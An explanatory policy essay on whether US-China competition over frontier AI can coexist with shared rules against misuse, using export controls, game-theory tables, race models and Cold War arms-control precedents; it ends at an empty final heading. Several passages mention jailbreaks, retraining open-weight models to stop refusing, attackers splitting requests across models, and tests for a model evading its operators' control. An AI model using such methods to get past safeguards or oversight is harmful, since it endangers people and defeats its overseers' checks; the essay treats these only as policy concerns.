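# US-China competition and cooperation over frontier AI: can a race to lead coexist with shared rules on misuse?

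## The race for frontier AI and the rules proposed against misuse

The United States and China are competing to have the most capable and most widely used artificial intelligence (AI), a contest American officials usually call the AI race. Both governments also say they want to stop people from using AI to hack, build weapons or do other serious harm. Chips, models and technical know-how largely determine who leads, and they also determine who can do damage, so a rule about them usually affects the competition too.

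Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a company feeds text, images and computer code through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program gradually changes those numbers to improve the network's outputs. The final numbers are the model's weights. Training can take months on many thousands of specialised chips. The processing power needed to train and run a model is called compute, and it is expensive. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Chan (2026) put the combined spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion in three years.

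A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet (a closed model), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify (an open-weight model). Most of the top American models are closed, and many of the top Chinese ones are open. The difference matters for safety because a company that serves a closed model can notice suspicious requests and cut the customer off. Once the weights are public, nobody can do that, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

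Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm. Chan's examples are AI-enhanced cyberattacks, deepfakes (fabricated pictures, video or sound of real people) and biological weapons. The term excludes accidents and systems that act against their makers' intentions. Non-state actors, meaning criminal groups, terrorist groups or individuals acting without a government, matter to US-China relations because they can use both countries' products. Chan describes a sophisticated attacker who spreads requests across American and Chinese models to exploit differences between companies' safety policies. Chan presents this as a real possibility rather than a documented case, but it explains why neither government could deal with the problem by policing only its own companies.

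### Misuse rules and capability limits

A misuse rule is a shared commitment about what people may do with AI or who may get it. For example, the two countries might agree that no AI company may let its models help anyone make a biological weapon. Each side could still build models as powerful as it liked.

A capability limit restricts how powerful an AI system a country or company may build. The usual example is a ban on training runs above a set size, which regulators would measure by the number of arithmetic operations in the training. They can count those operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Such a limit stops harmless uses along with harmful ones, and it takes away part of what the two countries are racing for.

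In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An act of Congress would not bind developers in China, so anyone who proposes such a limit soon has to say what China would do.

Some rules are hard to classify as either misuse rules or capability limits. A duty to test models before release is a misuse rule if the results only decide who gets access, but it becomes a capability limit if a bad result bars the company from building the model at all. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would not limit their capabilities, but it would hurt companies that attract users by publishing weights.

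Rules on governments' own conduct are even harder to agree on. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, Werbach (2025) points out that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military or intelligence value. Werbach thinks neither country is likely to give up its own ability to do such things. If that is right, the two countries could agree much more easily on rules against non-state actors than on rules that would also restrict their own armed forces and spies.

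### What leading can mean

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the race between the US and China into several contests: to build the best models, to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence services, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that the rest of the world uses. They also describe a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they want both countries to avoid.

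The United States leads on the first measure, the most capable model, with Chinese developers some months behind. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, by Hass, Chan and Edelman, opens with President Trump's remark that "we are leading China by a lot", but it is unclear which measure he meant.

The race looks different when measured by use abroad. David Sacks, as the White House's chief adviser on AI, said in a remark quoted by Kahl and Mitre that the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world runs on American technology and losing if 80 percent runs on Chinese technology. Chan found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, puts total downloads of Chinese open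 models above 10 billion. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times and never use it, and they leave out the closed American models that earn most of the money.

Chinese planners stress adoption at home as the measure of progress. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a central government policy, sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers care less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could match or outthink people in every area, than about efficient models, wide adoption and machines such as robots and self-driving cars. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building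 AGI. A researcher whom Harvard Kennedy School interviewed agrees with the planners and sees the spread of AI through the economy as the real goal of the contest.

Military advantage is the hardest to measure from outside. Kahl and Mitre say China has a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability, because the state requires civilian and military bodies to work together. They say American agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the latest models.

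How much a government would give up by accepting a misuse rule depends on which of these leads it wants to protect. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would barely affect any of them. A ban on publishing certain weights would make it harder for China to attract foreign users, and a ban on AI-assisted hacking would deprive both militaries of a capability they value.

### How the two governments describe their aims

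*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The Trump administration wants the world's most powerful systems to be American and other countries to adopt American models, hardware and standards. Its reason, given on the plan's *AI Action Plan* web page, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. To address misuse, the plan also calls for government testing of frontier models for national security risks and investment in biosecurity.

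On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella explains, so SI in an American official text means ordinary AI as well as the most advanced kind. It does not mean the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban.

China's president, Xi Jinping, speaks of cooperation to foreign audiences. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official transcript of a July speech in Shanghai, calls for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control. Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new international body in Shanghai. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching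 the national security concept", probably a complaint about American technology restrictions. Xi sounds more competitive when he addresses Chinese audiences. Werbach quotes him urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI.

Werbach distinguishes a race to be led from a race to be won. A race to be led has no visible end, so a government tries to stay ahead but also has reason to work on shared dangers, because its rival will still be there. Werbach sees this outlook in the Biden administration, which restricted China's access to chips while promoting safe AI at home, and finds something similar in China. A race to be won has a finish and a prize. If the winner goes on to dominate the world, a country that slows down to take precautions may lose everything. Werbach ascribes this view to the second Trump administration.

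The contrast is useful, but policies do not divide neatly along it. Werbach concedes that the two administrations differ less in substance than in style. Trump's officials have become more willing to let Chinese companies use American infrastructure because they see the spread of American technology as part of winning. Werbach also says that preventing catastrophic harm from frontier AI is the one subject of cooperation that survived the change of president.

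Individual officials also argue for both competition and cooperation. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Two months later, he told a New York audience how the two countries could compete while managing the risks of AI together.

### How an export control works

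An export control is a law that requires a government licence before goods, software or know-how go to certain foreign buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US system.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each type a classification number. A company that wants to sell abroad first finds the number for its product. The trade-law notice *Export control rules on foreign made goods to be amended* explains that the need for a licence depends on this number together with where the product is going, who will use it and for what. The same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse.

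The Entity List adds a check on the buyer. It names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence, and a listing can mean that sellers also need a licence for goods they could otherwise ship freely. For some listed companies, BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to most applications, which means officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it.

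These steps would achieve little on their own, because factories outside the United States make most of the world's advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule closes much of that gap by extending US licensing to certain goods made abroad. *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, published by BIS, explains the version for the Entity List, one of several, which has two tests. First, the product must be the direct result of specified technology or software under US control, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the result of such technology. Second, the seller must know that the product is going to a company that carries a special mark on the Entity List. A product that meets both tests needs a US licence even if it has never entered the United States.

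In 2020 BIS applied this rule to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips. If Huawei designs a chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, TSMC needs permission from Washington to fill the order, because its factory depends on equipment that embodies American technology and Huawei has the mark on the Entity List. Chan recounts that the American measures of that period blocked Huawei from using TSMC. BIS has continued to write such rules. In December 2024 it issued two more and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

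An export control is one country's decision, made without the other's agreement, so it is neither a misuse rule nor a capability limit in the sense above. It can still serve the purposes of both. Refusing a licence may keep a dangerous tool from a weapons maker or slow down a rival's whole AI industry, and the paperwork looks much the same in either case. This is one reason Chinese officials can interpret American arguments about safety as arguments about staying ahead.

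### The main actors

In Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent has become a public voice of the AI dialogue with China. The Commerce Department houses BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Chan reports that CAISI found Chinese models less resistant than American ones to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. In Beijing, the foreign ministry conducts AI diplomacy, and the commerce ministry runs China's export controls.

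Private companies make most of the technology. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the leading American models, and Nvidia designs the chips that developers in both countries most want to buy. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, while Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. A misuse rule between the two governments would have little effect unless these companies carried it out. Chan thinks governments have so far left most of the work on AI risks to companies.

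Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 that their governments would alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sending alerts does not set either country back in the race. It is unclear whether two governments competing to lead can also agree on misuse rules that restrain their own companies and agencies, and whether each would follow those rules when breaking them offered an advantage.

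## Why competition might defeat shared rules, and the replies

In May 2026, during a summit with Xi in Beijing, Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails because "we are competing with each other". A moment later he added that "we want to have some guardrails", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the interview. Bessent was more hopeful in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), saying the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted the talks would be happening if China were that far ahead.

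Trump treats rivalry as an obstacle to rules, while Bessent thinks being ahead makes rules possible. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when each might be right.

### A game with two countries

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to comply with a rule. A country that complies spares each of them 6 units of harm and pays 4 units in testing, staff and lost sales. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. If both comply, each avoids 12 units of harm and pays 4, for a net gain of 8. If only one complies, it avoids 6 and pays 4, for a net gain of 2, while the other avoids 6 and pays nothing. If neither complies, both gain 0.

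| Without a race | China complies | China does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | US 8, China 8 | US 2, China 6 |
| US does not comply | US 6, China 2 | US 0, China 0 |

The United States does better by complying whatever China does. Its payoff is 8 instead of 6 if China complies, and 2 instead of 0 if China does not. The same is true of China. Each would like the other to comply, but neither needs to trust the other before complying.

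Now add the race. A country that complies alone falls behind and loses another 3, and its rival gains 3.

| With a race | China complies | China does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| US complies | US 8, China 8 | US -1, China 9 |
| US does not comply | US 9, China -1 | US 0, China 0 |

Breaking the rule is now always the better choice. If China complies, the United States gets 9 by breaking the rule and 8 by keeping it. If China does not comply, the United States gets 0 by breaking it and -1 by keeping it. Both countries reason this way and each ends with 0, although each could have had 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The rule prevents as much harm as before, and the race has changed only what happens when one country follows it alone. A country gains 6 and loses 4 by complying, a net gain of 2, so the rule fails as soon as falling behind means losing more than 2.

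Shared rules can still hold if the two countries face this choice every year and can see what the other did. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first year but may lose 8 in every later year, once the other stops complying too. The threat of that loss won't deter cheating if it stays hidden, or if one year of it could settle the race for good. Werbach's "race to be won", with a finish and a prize, could be settled this way.

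### Which rules fit which table

A rule that AI companies must not help anyone make a biological weapon comes close to the case in the first table. Refusing such requests loses a company few customers, and an epidemic started by terrorists could reach both countries. Even McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and came away deeply sceptical of Beijing, accepts this much in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. An expert named Teng used the same reasoning as the first table, telling China Daily, a state newspaper, that cooperation on such risks is "not a concession; it is responsible self-protection".

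A ban on training runs above a set size belongs in the second table, because the greatest harm to a country that obeys it alone is falling behind. A ban on AI-assisted hacking by governments probably belongs there too.

Different kinds of rule can't be neatly assigned to separate negotiations when a misuse rule slows developers down. In May 2026 Trump cancelled an order on government testing of powerful models, hours before he was due to sign it, because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Two weeks later he signed a slightly reduced version, which set up voluntary testing thirty days before a model's release instead of ninety. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, thinks the fear behind the delay was exaggerated. Chinese developers have largely caught up with American ones since 2023, even though over that time they have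 had to register their models and test them before releasing them to the public. In the tests, a model answers thousands of questions on sensitive subjects and must get at least 90 percent "correct". Some companies waited months for approval, and others left the field.

Sheehan does not credit the regulations for that, and puts more weight on researchers, money and computing power. The case shows that a heavily regulated industry can gain on a lightly regulated one, but not how much faster China would have moved without the rules. The rules mainly delayed public release, so companies could keep building in the meantime. Still, if governments overestimate how far a safety test would set them back in the race, they may act as if they were in the second table when they are in the first.

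Rules on open-weight models raise a different difficulty because they would burden China more than the United States. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) expect Beijing to see American pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold China back, since Chinese companies depend on them to win users. In the game, the first table would describe the United States and the second China, so only the United States would comply. Washington is also badly placed to ask for restrictions, since it has none of its own and the AI Action Plan encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander would prefer that the two sides work together on safeguards that still function after a user has downloaded and changed the model.

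### Formal models of the race

In the tables, compliance is a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each competitor decide how careful to be.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 - e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

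When nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and with n teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 - µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 1 in 2 for two teams and 4 in 5 for five. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

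Surprisingly, the risk rises when every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team then sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes more risk when a rival is close. With µ and e at 1 again, the risk of disaster rises to 2 in 3 for two teams and 5 in 6 for five. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that more rivals mean more danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take big risks and, with more teams competing, a weak one rarely wins.

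The model is compatible with some openness between Washington and Beijing. The harmful information in the model is about who is ahead, and governments can share methods for testing an AI system's safety without revealing how good their best system is. The model also assumes that the race has one winner and that disaster comes from that winner's carelessness. It is therefore a better guide to hasty development and capability limits than to rules against misuse by criminals.

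*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) describes five conditions that make cooperation between companies likelier, and they apply to states as well. Four correspond to numbers in the second table. Cooperation is likelier when both sides gain a lot from it (the 8), when a lone cooperator loses little (the -1), when exploiting a cooperator brings little (the 9), and when both sides do badly if neither cooperates (the 0). The fifth condition is confidence that the other side will cooperate. A government that wants a rule to hold can try to change any of these, even while the rivalry continues.

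In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that 9 is too high a payoff for racing to superintelligence while the other country complies. States would race because they expect the winner to gain overwhelming military power. But a rival with the same expectation has reason to attack before the race is over, and the winner may lose control of the system it has built. If the payoff is 7 instead, each country does best by complying if the other complies, and by racing if the other races. They call this a trust dilemma. Restraint can last once each side is confident that the other will comply, because neither gains by cheating. But this only works with governments that believe in the danger. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump said in September 2026 that the people raising alarms were "bringing up things that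 won't happen".

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats more than on confidence. They predict that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. States would still compete economically while keeping specialised chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorists, so rivalry and misuse rules would coexist. The scheme's weakness is that governments must be able to tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, warns that uncertainty about this distinction could provoke pre-emptive attacks on data centres.

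### A lead as bargaining power

Bessent claims that a lead makes talks possible, and McGuire offers a reason why the country behind would agree to anything. When he wrote, just before the May summit, China was about eight months behind. That is close enough for Beijing to hope to catch up, so it refuses anything that would slow it down. McGuire wants a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls to widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. He thinks this is feasible because China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on American AI, and better American models would help Washington catch cheating. Until then, he would hold narrow talks on safety without expecting an agreement.

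Anthropic made a related argument in a May 2026 policy paper, writing that a large lead would also help American efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Anthropic also argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies on both sides will rush their products out and both governments will hesitate to regulate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead likewise lets the leader be more careful.

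But this plan requires the leader to accept limits when it needs them least. Trump cited the lead as his reason for cancelling the testing order. In September he said of the lead, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", and KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he did not want to govern the technology jointly with Xi. Nothing in his conduct suggests that a two-year lead would make him more willing to bargain than an eight-month one.

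The formula that supports McGuire can also be used against him, because the leader's caution depends on the lead divided by the enmity. If export controls doubled both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the leader would be exactly as careful as before. Controls also may not be able to produce such a lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

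### Acting in parallel or negotiating red lines

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes an approach that does not depend on who is ahead. Each government would take precautions for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to exchange methods, such as tests of whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators' control. Sheehan concedes that learning to test for an ability can be close to learning to build it, and suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. For example, a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving to an adversary.

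Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel", and it does not require trust. American officials could not take a Chinese official's word that Beijing was testing for some danger, but over several meetings they could probably tell whether the other side had thought hard about it. MacCarthy and Schonander favour the same approach and cite the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government wanted that policy anyway, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

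Parallel action suits the first table, where each side does better by complying whatever the other does. Shared methods could also help in the second table by making precautions less expensive. If the cost of complying fell from 4 to 2, a lone complier would end with 1 instead of -1, and two compliers would get 10 each, more than the 9 a side would get by cheating. Complying would again be the best choice. But some precautions will stay expensive, and parallel action doesn't stop each side from skipping them for fear of the other. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now, and admits that parallel action may not be enough.

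Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, favors negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Unlike parallel action, agreed red lines let each side know in advance what the other will treat as a breach. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also considers mutually acceptable red lines essential, at least for AI in nuclear command, where he thinks a complete ban is unrealistic. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports his views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, its survey of Chinese opinion after the summit.

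Triolo's list mixes easy and hard rules. A red line against terrorist use would restrain people whom neither government wants to protect, but red lines on cyber operations and model theft would restrain the governments' own agencies. MacCarthy and Schonander think the list goes beyond what the next phase of talks can deliver, and would postpone red lines until the two sides have built up some confidence. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, warns that binding constraints can weaken the parties that honour them (the -1 in the second table) and help those that do not (the 9).

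One way around this is to offer China something in return for compliance. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. This could compensate China for any disadvantage the pact caused it in the race. Sheehan objects that AI safety is too complicated to do well as a grudging favour to another country, and would walk away from talks if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips.

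### Distrust and where it comes from

Some Americans doubt that Beijing would keep any agreement. Bill Drexel, an analyst of US-China technology competition, and Hannah Kelley argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that the Chinese government's habit of mishandling crises makes an AI disaster there more likely. Such a government would also be a difficult partner in any agreement that relies on prompt, honest accident reports. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor, a news site, that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments.

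Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a bureaucratic problem that would remain even if trust improved. Neither government has an institution with both the technical skill to test models and authority over national security and diplomacy.

These doubts are a strong objection to rules of the second kind, where a country that keeps its word while the other cheats ends up worse off than with no rule. They matter much less in the first table, where the cheated country still gets 2. For example, an American company that refuses to help a terrorist with a pathogen makes Americans safer even if a Chinese company does not refuse. Distrust is also a reason to prefer rules that outsiders can check.

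The Cairo Review essay attributes much of the distrust to American policy. It says researchers first proposed restricting computing power to keep advanced AI from malicious users in general, but Washington then used the idea against China, with sweeping controls from October 2022 onwards. The essay argues that no set of guardrails can win worldwide acceptance without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American policy blocks progress towards one. It also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI with the help of chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

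Chinese scholars make a similar case. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whom AI Safety in China also quotes, sees a paradox in which each country's search for security through technological advantage leaves both less secure. Cai would welcome an exchange of incident reports and testing methods between equals, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. Bessent had something like that in mind, and *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) quotes him as planning to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". The official newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China's AI development instead of calling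 for dialogue.

Restrictions have not made agreement impossible, however. Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear weapons two years after the October 2022 controls, and China agreed to a new AI dialogue in May 2026 with chip controls still in force. The Cairo Review essay also asserts that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection to its military. That is hard to reconcile with Kahl and Mitre's account, in which the state requires civilian and military bodies to cooperate. Lifting the controls would immediately give up part of the American lead, and Beijing might not agree to any rule in return.

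### Slowing the race

If racing itself is the main danger, as Katzke and Futerman believe, misuse rules leave most of the problem unsolved. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to discuss the speed of development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. ChinaTechNews reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives their view some support, since in it competitors left to themselves can settle on a level of risk that all would be better off avoiding.

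A country or company that slowed down alone would be the lone complier. Anthropic's proposed pause is meant to avoid this by being conditional. Researchers at Fudan University say that leading laboratories in several countries would suspend work at the same time, subject to effective verification, and that the plan would fail without both the United States and China. Nobody would have to stop first, so the payoff of -1 for complying alone would no longer apply. Anyone who secretly carried on could still get the payoff of 9, so the plan depends on whether inspectors could find hidden training.

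Trump replied to Amodei that winning the race would itself help deal with the risks. The Fudan researchers have reservations because they see the proposal as part of a wider Anthropic strategy that includes defence work and political advocacy. Only months earlier, the company had asked Washington to tighten controls on China's access to computing power.

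## Earlier agreements between rivals: nuclear weapons and commercial hacking

For more than forty years, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union, while Washington and Moscow competed to build nuclear weapons. During that time the two governments also agreed on rules about nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, encounters between warships and the number of missiles, and those rules mostly held. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack companies for their commercial secrets, which is closer to a rule on AI misuse than the Cold War agreements were. About three years later, American officials said China was breaking that promise.

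### The Western embargo

The Western allies ran their embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which started work in January 1950. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc in troops or quantities of conventional weapons, so it relied on better technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the controls to this strategy, which would fail if Moscow could buy the same technology.

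CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials, and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A member could sell the most sensitive civilian goods to a communist country only if every other member agreed. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), CoCom probably rested on a gentlemen's agreement. There was no treaty, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored its decisions. Some technology still reached the Soviet bloc. France sold Poland semiconductor technology that probably helped Soviet chipmakers, and in the 1980s Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally supplied the Soviet Union with precision milling machines that can shape quieter submarine propellers.

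The length of CoCom's embargo list gives no sign that the West had to give up its embargo to get agreements with Moscow. CoCom cut the list after the Korean War, from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, according to estimates in the Office of Technology Assessment's report. But the list then grew by more than a third, to 161 items in August 1965, over the years in which Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and banned most kinds of nuclear test. It still had 151 items in September 1972, four months after their first agreements limiting missiles. The number of items is a crude measure, since one entry may cover far more trade than another.

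CoCom became more flexible as relations improved. The value of the sales it approved as exceptions rose from $8 million in 1968 to $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977. Commercial interest was probably as important as diplomacy. American companies led the world in computers and made about half of all requests for exceptions. But Washington also wanted the strictest embargo, and it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. Politics also affected CoCom's treatment of China, which was harsher than its treatment of the Soviet Union until 1957 and more lenient from 1985. The members closed CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

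### The nuclear agreements

| Agreement | What it restrained | What it left free | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | All weapons and operations | Regular test messages |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests and the size of arsenals | Air samples, seismometers and satellites |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and attempts by other members to build them | The arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers | International inspections of nuclear material in countries without the weapons |
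| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks by ships and aircraft | The size of fleets, and watching the other side's ships | Reports from crews, which the two navies discussed every year |
| SALT I, 1972 | The number of long-range missile launchers and of anti-missile defences | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile | Satellites |

The first two agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The United States proposed a direct link that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed the agreement in June. The Stanley Center (2020), an American peace and security foundation, calls the hotline the first exception to a long stalemate in arms control. The hotline carried text rather than voice. According to the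 official commentary on its founding document, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the United States used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent Moscow from misreading the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean. Leaders used it again in the 1973 war, and the two governments modernised it three times.

The test ban came six weeks after the hotline. It followed the shock of Cuba and growing public concern about radioactive fallout, as the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree how to verify a ban on them. The treaty has no international inspectors, and NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* explains that each country may check on the others with its own equipment. That was enough to detect tests in the open air, because their debris drifts across borders. Underground tests increased after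 the signing, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty therefore reduced a harm that both populations suffered while letting both governments keep improving their weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, more urgently after France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964, and this led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is the Cold War agreement closest in purpose to a rule against terrorist use of AI, because both rivals gained by keeping a weapon from third parties and neither had to give up its own. But countries without nuclear weapons had to promise never to get them, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. China called the treaty discriminatory and stayed out until 1992. Countries without frontier AI might object in the same way to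 a rule that Washington and Beijing wrote for everyone else.

American and Soviet ships often shadowed each other at close range in the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. Neither navy wanted an accident to start a war. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was comparatively easy to keep because captains follow orders and each crew can see when the other ship breaks the rules.

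SALT I is the only agreement of the five that resembles a capability limit. It consisted of a treaty on anti-missile defences and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. By 1972 each country could destroy the other, so extra launchers offered little advantage, and satellites could count missile silos and submarines under construction. The freeze did not cover the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both countries' arsenals kept growing as they added more.

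The two governments mostly set limits on things that each could observe. The Biological Weapons Convention, also agreed in 1972, shows the risk of setting limits without a way to check compliance. It banned a whole class of weapons but included no system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The embargo did not prevent these agreements, probably because Moscow wanted what each one offered, whether or not the West sold it computers. A hotline made accidental war less likely, and a freeze on launchers saved money and confirmed that the Soviet Union had caught up. Neither side had to offer the other anything extra to take part.

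### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

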